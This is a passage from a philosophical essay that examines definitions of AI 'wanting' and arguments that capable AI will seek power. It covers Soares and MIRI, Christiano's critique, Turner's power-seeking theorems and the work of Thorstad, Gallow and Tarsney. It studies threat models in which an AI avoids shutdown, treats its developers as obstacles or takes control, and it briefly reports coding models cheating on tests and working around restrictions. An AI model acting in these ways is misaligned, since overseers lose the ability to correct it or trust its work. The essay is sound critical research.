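The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel takes a middle position, which he developed for belief and extended to other attitudes. He holds that to have an attitude is to fit a certain pattern of dispositions closely enough, including dispositions to feel and think as well as to act. Owens (2014) defends a similar view of mental states and traces it to Gilbert Ryle. On this view, the Watchers fit much of the pattern for wanting sun, while the man with the radios fits little of the pattern for wanting them on. This seems right, but it is less useful for machines. If a robot acts as though it wants something and feels nothing, we can say only that it partly fits the pattern, and we have to look at which part it fits to predict what it will do.

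Maria Alvarez, whose view Lauria and Deonna also describe, thinks that a want has to show itself in at least some way, whereas a glass can be fragile without ever breaking. On her view, if someone never thinks about holidays, never looks forward to one and never considers taking one, he doesn't want one.

In *Machine wanting* (2013), the biologist Daniel McShea looks for wanting in a system's physical structure. He argues that wants are physical things or events, so no chain of pure logic can end in one, and a machine that only did logic would never want anything. He thinks all goal-directed systems consist of a smaller thing moving inside a larger field that directs it. A simple example is a bacterium swimming toward food. It is independent enough to wander off course, and the field brings it back.

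McShea's argument about logic seems too quick. We can't deduce a want from premises, but a running computer is also a physical system, not just a proof on paper. He allows that the field could be virtual, so ordinary computers might be able to simulate behaviour driven by wants. But he suspects that a physical field works better and that machines may need new hardware.

### What would count as evidence

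None of these accounts implies that an agent seeks every means to its ends, but they differ in how they connect having an end with seeking the means to it, and in what an engineer should look for in the delivery robot.

| What wanting is | Link to seeking the means | Evidence that the robot wants to deliver |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure in the imagined outcome | Contingent: the Watchers seek nothing | Signs that it feels pleasure when it represents a delivery |
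| Driving reward-based learning | Contingent: learning usually affects action | A learning signal that depends on representing parcels as delivered |
| The outcome's appearing good | Contingent: the agent may be unable to act, or wired wrongly | A state that presents deliveries as good, and doesn't just count them |
| A pattern of acting, feeling and thinking | Partly necessary: seeking the means is part of the pattern, but exceptions are possible | Several of these dispositions together |
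| A smaller thing directed by a larger field | Contingent for any particular means: the field may not lead to it | The nested structure, and a return to course after a disturbance |

With evidence of this kind, we could test whether robots that want to deliver parcels charge their batteries. We would have to test machines even if we were sure of the answer for people. Pleasure usually moves people to act because of how human brains are built, and an engineer could build a machine in which the corresponding state did something else.

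## The behavioural definition of wanting in arguments about AI risk

Some of the best-known arguments that AI is dangerous rely on a definition of wanting based on what a system does. They don't depend on whether a language model enjoys imagining an outcome, which nobody knows how to check. Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, set out such a definition in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things in the behaviorist sense* (2023). He was responding to critics who asked when the people who had expected "agents" would change their minds, since language models had become useful without seeming to want much.

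An AI wants an outcome "in the behaviourist sense" if it brings that outcome about from many different starting points and past many different obstacles. It need not feel anything like human longing. Soares thinks we might start talking about a blender's goals, without making any strong claim about what was going on inside it, if it spat out the oranges someone had put in it, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Nobody would say that an ordinary blender wants to blend apples.

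He then argues roughly as follows:

1. Long tasks, such as a new kind of large engineering project, take place in a world full of surprises.
2. A system that wandered off toward a new target whenever something went wrong would rarely finish one.
3. So a system that reliably finishes them keeps turning back toward some target, whatever gets in its way.
4. That is what wanting means in the behaviourist sense.

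In 2023, AI systems were bad at long tasks and didn't seem to want much, and Soares concludes that these are more or less the same fact.

It isn't clear how strong he thinks the connection is. He claims only a correlation in his title, but in the text he says that the connection feels "almost tautological", and that imagining success at long tasks without more wanting is imagining "a contradiction—or at least an extreme surprise". If such success is a contradiction, no experiment could bear on the connection, but an extreme surprise could happen.

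Step 4 is the definition, and step 3 is nearly true by definition, since reliably finishing a task includes getting past whatever goes wrong. Most of the factual content is in step 1. A task can be long without requiring any steering. For example, a delivery robot could carry parcels along a fixed route for ten years in a yard where nothing else ever moved. But Soares means tasks whose obstacles nobody could list in advance, and it is hard to see how a fixed routine would cope with those. He also gives the example of people, who would eat few good meals and impress few friends if they gave up at the first difficulty.

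Soares also claims, with what he says is even less argument, that the target need not be the one the developers trained the AI to pursue. Evolution in effect trained humans to pass on their genes, and aliens watching early humans might have thought that humans wanted to do so. The invention of birth control revealed that humans had really been after things that usually went along with passing on genes, like good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. (One commenter thinks attentive aliens would have noticed early, since an Egyptian medical papyrus from about 1850 BCE already contains contraceptive recipes.) An AI may likewise do well in training because it pursues things that go along with what its developers intended. If they discover this later and try to shut it down, Soares expects the AI to treat them as one more obstacle.

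That expectation goes beyond the definition. A wide variety of obstacles can include broken tools, missing data and unreliable suppliers without including the people who set the task. An AI that works around a missing file may still stop when its user tells it to.

### A definition of purpose from 1943

The approach is much older than language models. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow called behaviour purposeful if we can interpret it as directed toward a goal. They defined a goal as a final condition in which the behaving object has a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo meets this definition because it keeps correcting its course according to how far off it is. A clock doesn't, even though people make clocks for a purpose,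 because its hands don't move toward any final condition.

Philosophers, among them Richard Taylor and Israel Scheffler, pointed out that an agent may fail to reach its goal, or the goal may not exist. A cat can wait all afternoon at a mouse hole with no mouse in it, and explorers have looked for the fountain of youth. Since there is no mouse in the hole and no fountain, the cat and the explorers can't stand in any relation to what they are after. Soares partly avoids this problem by talking about outcomes instead of objects, but his definition requires the system to cause the outcome, and no explorer ever drank from the fountain. We could loosen the definition and ask what a system would achieve in an easier setting. That would cover a good chess program that loses because it happens to play only stronger ones, but it wouldn't cover the explorers.

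The behavioural definition makes some capability part of wanting. This makes it easier to connect wanting with success at long tasks, because wanting is already partly defined by success. It also makes the definition less useful to someone worried about a system that wants something harmful but can't get it yet.

The other old objection is that the same behaviour can fit several goals. A robot that delivers every parcel to its address also wears down its tyres, but nobody thinks it wants worn tyres. Soares's mention of obstacles helps, because we could fit more durable tyres and see whether the robot looks for gravel to wear them down. But this only works if someone thinks of the right obstacle. Delivering parcels and pleasing the owner go together in almost every situation the robot meets, so it may be a long time before anyone sees a case where it can do only one of them. Soares's claim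 about training targets depends on ambiguities of this kind.

### From thermostats to beavers

Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky kept this use of the word in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Learning to Want*, part of the book's online supplement, they say that AIs capable of impressive enough feats will tend to want things. They mean that the AIs will behave *as though* they want things, by reliably steering toward certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting when circumstances change, whether or not they have anything like human feelings.

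Another part of the supplement, *The Road to Wanting*, presents "wantlike" behaviour as a matter of degree. A rock rolling downhill shows almost none, but an object that kept changing course to avoid getting stuck in ravines would show some. A thermostat keeps a house between 70°F and 74°F in many kinds of weather, but if its thermometer sticks at 67°F, it will run the heater forever without detecting the fault.

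Wasps sometimes do better. In 1915 the entomologist Jean-Henri Fabre described a wasp that drags a cricket to her burrow, leaves it at the entrance and goes in to check for problems. When Fabre moved the cricket a few inches away, she dragged it back and checked the burrow again, and he reported repeating this forty times. In another colony of the same species, a wasp took the cricket straight in after two or three rounds. Yudkowsky and Soares say that this second wasp behaves as though she can learn from a policy that failed. Beavers probably go further and can look for whatever will stop a leak.

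These examples add a reason to *expect* wantlike behaviour, which a definition can't provide. A driver who has learned the map can plan journeys that a memorised list of turns doesn't cover. Yudkowsky and Soares think that evolution kept favouring minds that can plan because they cope with more obstacles, and that even a little planning helps animals far less intelligent than humans. Otherwise a mouse would have kept a spider-sized brain, which uses less energy. If training an AI works similarly, then rewarding it for results will tend to produce a planner, though this claim about training could be wrong.

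A map helps a driver get anywhere. A taxi driver who knows the streets well can get round closed roads and go wherever the passenger asks. Someone who watched one trip to the airport might conclude that she is determined to get there, but she drives the next passenger to the theatre just as skilfully.

### Two senses of "want"

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped develop methods for training language models on human feedback, raised this problem in the comments on Soares's post. If a system is good at answering "Which action would maximise the expected amount of X?", we can't yet tell whether it wants X. When we ask the same question about Y, it may still be pursuing X, or it may simply be good at working out which actions lead to which consequences.

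Christiano says nobody denies that a language model, asked how to achieve something, can suggest ways round obstacles. Arguments about AI risk need more than that, because they depend on people being unable to control or test what the AI wants. He thinks "most of the oomph is coming from equivocating between definitions of want". The argument he has in mind runs roughly like this:

1. An AI that succeeds at long tasks wants something.
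2. An AI that wants something will undermine tests and safety measures.
3. So an AI that succeeds at long tasks will undermine tests and safety measures.

| What "wants" means | Premise 1 | Premise 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Pursues whatever the prompt asks for, past obstacles | True, almost by definition | **Fails:** a new prompt changes what the AI pursues |
| Holds a goal that users can't redirect | **Fails:** success at the tasks doesn't establish it | Plausible, though it needs an argument |

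An AI that wants things only in the sense of following its prompt could still cause trouble during a task if someone asked for something that a safety measure prevents. But whoever wrote the prompt could change it. The general conclusion requires one meaning of "want" that makes both premises true, and success at long tasks doesn't supply it.

Christiano agrees that more powerful systems are more likely to want things, but he doesn't think the length of the task has much to do with it. In his view, a system that gets high reward in many different contexts is likely to want reward, or something that consistently goes along with it, and each new language model gives some evidence about this. He also says that people who call language models "not very want-y" mean that the models don't seem to care about their training objective or have stable preferences, so showing that a model can get around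 obstacles doesn't answer them.

One commenter replied that the definition of wanting shouldn't include people's inability to control an AI. On this view, Soares is right that success at long tasks goes with wanting, and how far people will be able to see and control those wants is a separate question. This seems a sensible way to use the word, but it leaves premise 2 without support, so anyone who wants the conclusion has to argue for that premise separately.

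Another commenter made a point close to Christiano's, that a person can work out a plan for destroying the world without wanting to destroy it. Someone replied that this changed the question. Soares had asked whether an AI could do long tasks without wanting *anything*, and he readily accepts that it could do them without wanting what its users asked for. The person with the plan probably wants something else, such as winning an argument about AI, just as the taxi driver with no wish to go to the airport wants the fare. This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that a capable system must want nothing at all. It is weaker as evidence that a particular model has a further goal. We know from the rest of the driver's life that she wants money, and we would need some comparable sign from the model.

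### Asking again at every step

The critics' alternative is a system that answers questions about what to do and doesn't care what happens afterwards. Soares had argued elsewhere, in a passage a commenter quoted, that such a system can't hand over a finished plan for a hard task, because a plan that covered every possible result of every experiment would be too big.

If a chess opponent has 30 possible replies to each move, a complete plan covering ten replies has to allow for 30¹⁰, or about 590 trillion, sequences. Players instead wait to see each reply and then think again. Soares calls reasoners a way of compressing plans, and concludes that someone who wants a hard task done will need a reasoner that keeps working as the results come in.

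That seems right, but the critics answered that we could ask the system for a good next action, see what happens and ask again. One critic imagined an AI that works toward objectives over six months, while a human rates each hour of its work by how much it seems to help. Such an AI might care only about taking actions the rater will approve of, and not about where things stand after six months. The critic admitted that this kind of training might produce a much less effective AI. If it does, developers will be tempted to reward long-run results instead, and the case for lasting wants gets stronger.

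Steven Byrnes, who also works on AI alignment, reviewed Soares's post for the forum LessWrong's selection of the best posts of 2023. He thought it had one important insight, which wasn't new. Language models don't try hard to pursue long-term goals on their own, which relieves people worried about AI but disappoints investors who want an AI that can found and run a company. The closer investors get to having such an AI, the less reason there will be for that relief.

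But Byrnes voted strongly against including the post. He found it unclear what Soares was arguing against, and he complained that the post didn't mention the well-known ways in which things might still turn out well:

- An AI could want to finish its task and also want to act with integrity, and the second want could win when they conflict. People manage this.
- Developers could build the want in such a way that betraying them never looks attractive to the AI, even in unfamiliar situations. Byrnes thinks this is sound in principle and has doubts about the practicalities.
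- People could decide not to build AIs that pursue long-term goals on their own, despite the money to be made.

Premise 2 may be false even if "want" means holding a goal that users can't redirect, because an AI might also want to act with integrity. It might care about its project more than its users would like and still refuse to tamper with a safety test.

### The overturned chessboard

MIRI's *The Problem*, a separate introduction to its views published in 2025, illustrates goal-oriented behaviour with the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish won't give up on winning or go easy out of mercy, whatever its opponent does, and if its plan is blocked, it immediately finds another. Soares also uses chess, saying that a program's ability to win however you move is the same thing as its ability to steer the board toward checkmate.

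One commenter pointed out that a chess program will do nothing if you turn over the board, swap the pieces or refuse to move them for it. The program has no representation of the game as something happening in the real world. If it wants to win, then knowing that an AI "wants" something tells us little about what it will do outside its task. If it doesn't want to win, then an AI can plan many moves ahead without wanting anything.

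Soares can accept that Stockfish wants to win, but only in the sense that it can overcome a certain range of obstacles. It keeps playing towards a win whatever legal move its opponent makes, but does nothing if someone overturns the board. Saying that it wants to win is therefore incomplete unless we also say which obstacles it can overcome. Stockfish still couldn't deal with an overturned board if it played a longer game, so the length of a task isn't a good measure of this range. MIRI would say that real-world tasks are different because people can be obstacles, and an AI trying to move a ball up a hill would treat a person in the way as it would treat a wall. It might, but an AI can also learn during training to go around some obstacles and to stop when it meets others.

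Whether a system wants something under this definition also depends on what we count as the system. Developers often run a language model in a loop, with tools, a memory and a standing instruction. One commenter suggested drawing a box around the model alone and then around the whole loop. The model alone may show only a tendency to give a good answer to each request, while the loop can pursue an outcome for days. Being part of the loop doesn't by itself make the model more than a tool, just as a calculator is still a tool when it is part of a machine that pursues a goal.

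Another commenter compared this to corporations, which can pursue long-term goals that their workers don't care about. Someone replied that the workers want to satisfy their bosses, so the parts of the corporation still want something. Yudkowsky and Soares stress a similar distinction in *The Road to Wanting*. They write that the engineers who built Deep Blue, the IBM program that played Garry Kasparov, wanted fame and promotions, but that it would be a mistake to think Deep Blue wanted the engineers to become famous.

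If the loop is what wants things, its owner can change the instruction and get a loop that wants something else, which supports Christiano's view. But a loop that is already running might treat attempts to change its instruction as an obstacle, even if the model inside it has no lasting preferences. To know whether people can redirect such a system, we have to look at how the whole system responds while it is running.

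### Stadium builders and vets

*MIRI’s “The Problem” hinges on diagnostic dilution* raises an objection that would stand even if everyone agreed on what "want" means. MIRI holds that solving problems over a long time is essentially the same thing as goal-oriented behaviour, and that capable goal-oriented systems will treat people who might interfere as threats. The critic restates this, in what the post calls a caricature, for an AI that builds football stadiums:

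1. We have an AI that builds football stadiums on its own.
2. It will do many goal-directed things.
3. Systems that pursue goals often try to eliminate agents that threaten them.
4. So the stadium builder is likely to try to eliminate agents that threaten it.

Let X be "it builds stadiums", Y "it is goal-directed" and A "it tries to eliminate threatening agents". We want to know P(A | X), the probability of A given X. If X implies Y, then learning Y adds nothing to X, so

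P(A | X) = P(A | X and Y).

The argument uses P(A | Y) instead, replacing what we know about the system with a vaguer claim that follows from it. The critic calls this mistake *diagnostic dilution*.

The post's example is a vet named Bob. Vets can prescribe medicines, and most people who can prescribe medicines can prescribe Ozempic, a diabetes drug, to patients, but it doesn't follow that Bob probably can. Suppose 95 out of 100 prescribers are doctors and 5 are vets. Then 95% of prescribers can prescribe Ozempic, but none of the vets can. The same inference gives the right conclusion about a doctor only because it happens to agree with what we already knew about doctors.

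We accept that the stadium-building AI is goal-directed because we can imagine what the job involves. It has to deal with unreliable suppliers, negotiate planning permission and finish the stadium instead of spending the money on a statue out front. Imagining the rest of the job in the same way doesn't show that the AI has to eliminate anyone. We only conclude that it does when we stop thinking about stadiums and start thinking about goal-directed agents in general.

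This is a fair criticism of the argument as the post states it. But a stadium builder may do things it doesn't have to do, and the critic accepts that there may be technical reasons for expecting the worst. If someone attacks the AI while it works, it may well need to deal with threats. Even then, it could defend itself against hackers without defending itself against the people entitled to give it orders.

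The other possibility is that a smart, somewhat goal-directed AI picks up the remaining habits of goal-directed agents as it generalises from its training. The critic thinks MIRI should have stated this assumption, and doubts it because a team of AI lawyers, managers and builders, each with a record on smaller projects, could put up a stadium without any of them acquiring new habits. Coding models, the critic adds, seem to want their code to pass its tests and sometimes cheat, but as of 2025 the critic had not seen them talk users into easier specifications. Later models have worked around restrictions both in tests and in use.

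Several commenters thought that the argument relied too heavily on the stadium example. Humans already know how to build stadiums and can check the result, whereas people hope to use superintelligent AI for things like eliminating all diseases. The critic replied that eliminating diseases would still consist of recognisable science, negotiation and project management. Another commenter suggested an AI that runs a stadium to maximise income, and so is never finished. Such an AI might see taking over the global economy as a good idea. The critic answered that this replaces a *task* with a *goal*. The original premise was only that the AI builds stadiums, and the argument was supposed to show that it does so because it has a dangerous kind of goal.

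The most precise objection uses the same symbols. Every system that is X and not A is also Y and not A, so

P(X | Y) × P(not A | X) ≤ P(not A | Y).

For the prescribers, this means that vets can make up at most 5% of the total, and they make up exactly 5%. Now let X be "it does long, complex tasks". Suppose that 95% of goal-directed systems would try to eliminate threats, but only 10% of systems that do long tasks would. Then systems that do long tasks can make up at most 0.05 / 0.9, or about 5.6%, of goal-directed systems. The commenter found this hard to believe, since such systems are the standard example of goal-directedness.

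The critic replied that any particular way of completing a long task is a tiny part of the space of imaginable goal-directed agents. But the commenter was asking about everything that does long tasks, which together might make up a large part of it. We can't use the formula to decide who is right, because nobody has said how to count imaginable agents. For the systems that developers will build, we would do better to ask how they were made and what they have done so far.

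### Longer tasks since 2023

AI systems have become much better at long tasks since Soares wrote. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person would need to do a task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that public models reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Most of the tasks involve software.

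By Soares's definition, these systems want things more than the models of 2023 did. To finish a program that would take a skilled person 27 hours, an agent has probably had to get past failed tests, confusing error messages and plans that didn't work. MIRI predicted that AI systems would appear more goal-oriented as they got better at long tasks, and in this sense they do.

It is much less clear whether they have lasting goals of their own. METR gives a model one task after another, and the model works on whichever one it gets, as we would expect from a system that pursues whatever the prompt asks for. But a model with a lasting goal might also do every task well, if good results helped it get something it wanted later. Success at the tasks fits both descriptions, as the delivery robot's daily visits to the charger did. We also can't infer from a time horizon what a model would do if its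 user cancelled the task after 20 hours.

Christiano had asked Soares to name a task that AI wouldn't be able to do before it wanted things. A commenter pointed to a test Soares had proposed in another discussion, which was to train a model only on text from before 1990 and see whether it comes up with certain later ideas about what a superintelligent machine should aim for. Passing would be evidence of original thinking but not necessarily of wanting, because a model could think originally about whatever its user asked.

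Another commenter predicted that AIs would manage long tasks without a general tendency to pursue goals across situations. He gave a 70% chance that by December 2025 an AI could write novels that readers liked at least as often as a random novel from an American bookstore. Someone objected that the ability to write novels was the easy part to measure. People mainly disagreed about whether such an AI would still be a tool, and nobody had proposed a test for that.

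## Whether "agents that want things seek power" is true by definition

Bostrom gave the claim that agents with ends seek power its best-known statement in 2012. He held that for some things, such as resources, "their attainment would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across a wide range of goals and situations. He inferred that these things are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Thorstad thinks we should examine this inference, and he separates three claims:

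- *Goal Realization:* some things, power among them, would raise the chance of achieving a wide range of goals.
- *Goal Pursuit:* a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:* they would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Thorstad notes that most people pursue money to some degree, but far fewer rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Arguments that AI threatens humanity's existence depend on Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, but instrumental convergence is usually stated only as Goal Realization or Goal Pursuit.

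### What a definition could deliver

Goal Realization doesn't mention agents that want things, so no definition of *wanting* could make it true, but Carlsmith's definition of *power* does. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow describes another such definition, on which power is the ability to pursue your ends effectively at no cost. More power in this sense is bound to be useful, but so are cost-free birthday candles, and we don't expect a superintelligent AI to hoard candles. We also can't tell from this definition what power would look like for an agent whose ends we don't know, or whether its having more would leave people with less.

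Goal Pursuit is a claim about what agents do, so a definition of wanting could help establish it. Suppose an agent values outcome X at 10 and has a 0.6 chance of getting it. Seizing a resource would raise the chance to 0.9, but other people need the resource, and the agent gives a weight of 5 to not harming them.

- Gain from seizing the resource: (0.9 − 0.6) × 10 = 3
- Cost of harming others: 5

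The agent leaves the resource alone. We would ordinarily say that it wants X but wants something else more in this case. On that description, it is a counterexample to the claim that whoever wants X takes whatever would make X more likely.

Under a strict behavioural definition, wanting X means taking any action that one believes would make X more likely, so this agent doesn't want X. A more cautious defender might say that it wants X only weakly, or that it wants only X without harm, as Millie wanted only milk that wasn't spoiled. Under any of these descriptions, the agent is no longer a counterexample to the claim.

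But the first two lead to bad predictions. Suppose the observer ignores the agent's concern for others and thinks the only drawback to seizing the resource is the effort, which she puts at 1. To explain the refusal, she has to conclude that X is worth less than 1 ÷ 0.3, or about 3.3, to the agent. Someone then offers to sell the agent an equally useful resource that nobody else needs, at a price worth 2 to it. The observer expects it to decline, but it buys, because it still gains 3 from the resource. She would have been even more surprised if she had denied that it wanted X at all.

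Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank has the same structure, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. On the strict definition, he doesn't want money, and hardly anyone else does either. The claim "everyone who wants money is willing to rob a bank" is then true but applies to very few people.

The strict definition even implies Catastrophic Goal Pursuit for any end that a takeover would make more likely, because under that definition no amount of harm counts against a useful means. But we would then need evidence that a given machine wants things in this sense, and success at ordinary tasks isn't such evidence. Christiano made this point when he objected to switching between definitions of "want".

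On any looser definition, the result depends on how much the agent cares about different things. Thorstad describes two ways it could go badly. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the agent cares far too little about people losing control. In the example, the weight on not harming others would be 2 instead of 5. In *rapid swamping*, the agent cares about people, but it can achieve so much of its goal that the goal outweighs that concern. If the resource raised the agent's chance of getting two Xs, rather than one, by the same amount, the gain would be 6, and the agent would seize the resource.

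Thorstad doubts that advanced systems will have values like these. He asked the language model GPT-4o to suppose that its only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up research. It said it would not and gave sensible moral reasons. This is weak evidence about what a system would do, since a system can recognise the right answer without acting on it. Still, he is right that the usual examples of training gone wrong don't establish such extreme values. For example, one program that learned to open chests with keys went on to collect keys and ignore the chests, but that behaviour is far less extreme than disempowering humanity.

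### A theorem about keeping options open

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, looked for a proof that doesn't rely on intuitions about agents. They model the world as a finite set of states, with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function R gives each state a number, and the agent discounts later rewards, so that a reward *t* steps away counts only γᵗ as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. V\*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would collect if it started in state s and acted perfectly from then on. The power of a state is

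POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[ V\*(s) − R(s) ]

E is the average over many possible reward functions. We subtract R(s) because power shouldn't include the reward for being in the current state. The fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

Suppose a robot stands in front of two doors. The left door leads to a hall with one exit, and the right door leads to a hall with three. Each exit leads to a different room that the robot can never leave. The halls give no reward, and each room gives a random reward between 0 and 1 at every step.

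- *Left hall:* the robot has to take what its one room pays, which is 1/2 on average. The power of this hall is 1/2.
- *Right hall:* the robot can pick the best of three rooms, which pays 3/4 on average. The power of this hall is 3/4.

A robot that acts perfectly will go to whichever of the four rooms gives the most reward. Each room is equally likely to be the best, and three of them are to the right, so going right is optimal in three quarters of cases.

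The result doesn't depend on rewards being spread evenly between 0 and 1. Take any four different rewards, say 1, 2, 3 and 4. There are 24 ways to assign them to the rooms, and in 18 of them the 4 is behind the right door. Turner and colleagues use this kind of count to say what is optimal for "most" reward functions. Roughly, they prove that if the options behind one door include a copy of the options behind another, with the states relabelled, then the first door is optimal under at least as many rearrangements of the rewards as the second. Suppose the single room on the left stands for being switched off, and the rooms on the right stand for things the robot could do if it stayed on. Then most rearrangements make it optimal to avoid being switched off.

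This is a real result, and it doesn't follow from the meaning of "want" or "power". It gets its content from several assumptions:

- *The agent acts perfectly for its reward function.* Turner and colleagues treat this as a reasonable way to represent a highly intelligent agent. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), goes on to extend the theory to policies that agents learn.
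- *All rearrangements of the rewards count equally.* This would be a poor description of a robot whose developers had trained it to switch off when asked.
- *The agent is patient enough.* Suppose the two halls also pay random rewards, and the robot cares only about its next step. It then compares the halls and ignores the rooms, so each door is optimal half the time.
- *Someone has divided the world into states correctly.* We got three quarters because there were three rooms on the right and one on the left.

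Thorstad argues against the last of these with a thought experiment called Dreamland. Suppose we replace the room where the robot is switched off with nine connected rooms where it does harmless things like counting sheep. It can move between these rooms but never leave them. Nine of the twelve rooms are now on the left, so going left is optimal in three quarters of cases. If the theorem predicts behaviour, we could make most agents harmless by telling them about Dreamland.

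A natural reply is that a sensible agent wouldn't care which sheep it counted, so the nine rooms should count as one. But then counting rooms isn't enough, because we also have to ask whether the agent cares about the differences between the three rooms on the right. The café customer's choices raised the same problem of how finely to describe the options.

Thorstad also doubts that rearranging rewards shows much about how a real agent might have turned out. He could help an old lady across the street, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and he values these options at 1, −100, −150 and −500. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign these values to the options, the highest-valued option is a crime. That doesn't mean he is lucky not to be a criminal, because he didn't get his values from a random shuffle. Training doesn't shuffle values either. It may still produce bad ones, but finding out how often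 requires studying training, which the theorem doesn't model.

Even if the theorem did predict that agents would avoid being switched off, those agents might not take control from people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents", but they present this as an extrapolation from their results.

### Plans, goals and a box of gas

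Turner has since criticised the popular claim that instrumental convergence is a fact about the space of possible plans and has nothing to do with AI psychology. People who make this claim imagine drawing a plan at random from all those that would achieve some extremely hard technical goal, and they expect that carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

In 2026 Turner argued that this confuses two claims. His theorems are about which actions are worthwhile for most *goals*, whereas this claim is about most *plans* that achieve one hard goal. He thinks both need assumptions about how an AI chooses its plans. Supposing that it picks one at random is already such an assumption, and an AI that hates lying would choose a different plan from one that hates people. The world determines which plans would work and how much success an agent gives up by sticking to safe ones, but not whether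 the agent will stick to them.

The agent that left the resource alone illustrates this. The chances of 0.6 and 0.9 are facts about its situation, and so is the 0.3 drop in its chance of X when it leaves the resource alone. The values of 10 and 5 are facts about the agent. We need all four numbers to predict what it will do.

One commenter replied with an example from physics. Two equal containers of gas are connected by an open sliding door. You can't close the door at a moment when more than 55% of the particles are on the left, because almost no arrangements are that lopsided. With ten thousand particles, you would need more than 5,500 on the left, when the average is 5,000 and the standard deviation is 50. This is a good explanation even though it doesn't mention how you close the door. In principle, a very fast machine could track the particles and let them through in only one direction,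 but that exception doesn't matter when someone closes the door by hand.

Similarly, dangerous plans might be so common among the successful ones that almost any AI we actually build would choose one. The commenter doesn't claim that they are, only that Turner can't rule this out by noting that how an AI selects plans matters in principle. This seems right. But we can ignore how you close the door because we know that collisions mix the particles without favouring either side, and we can't assume the same of training. Training favours some plans over others, and it may favour dangerous ones, if they succeed more often, or safe ones, if developers reward those.

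### What random desires make likely

Gallow accepts, for the sake of argument, that we should treat the desires of a superintelligent, perfectly rational agent, whom he calls Sia, as a random draw. He assumes that how much we expect her to like an outcome is the same for every outcome, that she is as likely to like an outcome more than expected as to like it less by the same amount, and that how much she likes one outcome is no evidence of how much she likes any other. When Sia has *n* options, Gallow calls an option convergent if the probability that she chooses it is greater than 1/*n*. This is a low bar, since with a hundred options, one she chooses 2% of the time would pass.

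Sia is as likely to prefer one option to another as the reverse. With three or more options, though, some can be more likely than others to rank first, and Gallow finds three biases.

*She favours options that leave less to chance.* Suppose one option is certain to lead to a particular outcome, and two others are each a coin toss between two outcomes. She values a coin toss at the average of its two outcomes, which tends to be less extreme than the value of a single outcome. So the certain option is more likely than either coin toss to be her favourite, and also more likely to be her least favourite. If her desires follow a normal distribution, she picks the certain option about 37% of the time and each coin toss about 32%.

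*She often prefers to keep her present desires.* Suppose she will later choose between *a* and *b*, and could first change her desires so that she is sure to choose *a*. If she keeps her desires, she gets whichever of two outcomes she now likes better, while changing them gives her a third outcome, in which she has *a* and different desires. If all three are equally likely to be her favourite, she keeps her desires two thirds of the time.

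*She favours options that lead to more choices later.* If someone offers her five prizes, one a day, and she can take only one, she turns down the first four times out of five. The reasoning is the same as for the robot and the two doors.

Gallow doesn't think these biases amount to seeking power. If Sia made herself more intelligent, she might leave more to chance, since she can't foresee what she would then decide. And an option that can lead to more choices may not be safe. Suppose Sia can end a game by taking a safe option, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. If she picks a complete plan at the start and sticks to it, she is much more likely to play roulette than to take the safe option.

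A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that he was comparing the wrong things. Sia may be just as likely to prefer a plan that makes a million small changes to the world as one that first improves Sia's technology and then makes 999,999 larger changes. But nearly all of the *best* plans could still begin by improving technology, which is what people usually mean by instrumental convergence. The commenter suggested asking how likely each *first step* is.

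That is a better question, but the answer still depends on what we assume about desires. Suppose a robot on a straight track will make three moves, each one metre left or right. Before it starts, it can fit a bigger motor that makes each move ten metres.

- *Without the motor*, it can end up at −3, −1, 1 or 3.
- *With the motor*, it can end up at −30, −10, 10 or 30.

If how much it likes each position is independent of how much it likes the others, its favourite is equally likely to be in either list, so it fits the motor half the time. Suppose instead that it wants to get as close as it can to a target that is equally likely to be anywhere from −30 to 30. It needs the motor unless the target is within 6.5 metres of the start, so it fits the motor about 78% of the time.

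The bigger motor gives the robot a longer reach but no more options. Reach is valuable when similar outcomes are similarly good, as they usually are for people. Another commenter on Gallow's draft criticized his assumption that the outcomes are independent on these grounds. The commenter added that the only non-arbitrary way to say which goals are likely is to look at what our training methods produce. Gallow concludes that we need empirical work on what AI systems will want, if they want anything.

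### When options can be ranked by power

Tarsney thinks there is more truth in the traditional thesis. He measures an agent's power by the set of *lotteries* it can bring about, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with their probabilities. He assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and prefers some outcomes to others, but that we have no reason to expect it to prefer any particular outcome to another.

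If one situation offers every lottery that another does and some extra ones, the agent is more likely to choose it. If the first set of lotteries surrounds the second with room to spare in every direction, the agent is practically certain to choose the first situation. Survival often fits this pattern, since an agent that survives can usually do nothing and get the same outcome as if it had died, and can get other outcomes too. Gallow would object that such results are close to tautologies. Tarsney admits they are elementary, but points out that they also imply that an agent certain to prefer the larger set will accept at least a small risk to get it.

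Real choices rarely look like this, because taking one option usually means giving up something that another would allow. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an agent must choose between two powers. With a *veto*, it can rule out one outcome, and the other three become equally likely. With a *boost*, it can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the others get 1/6 each. Here is how much each power is worth to two different agents:

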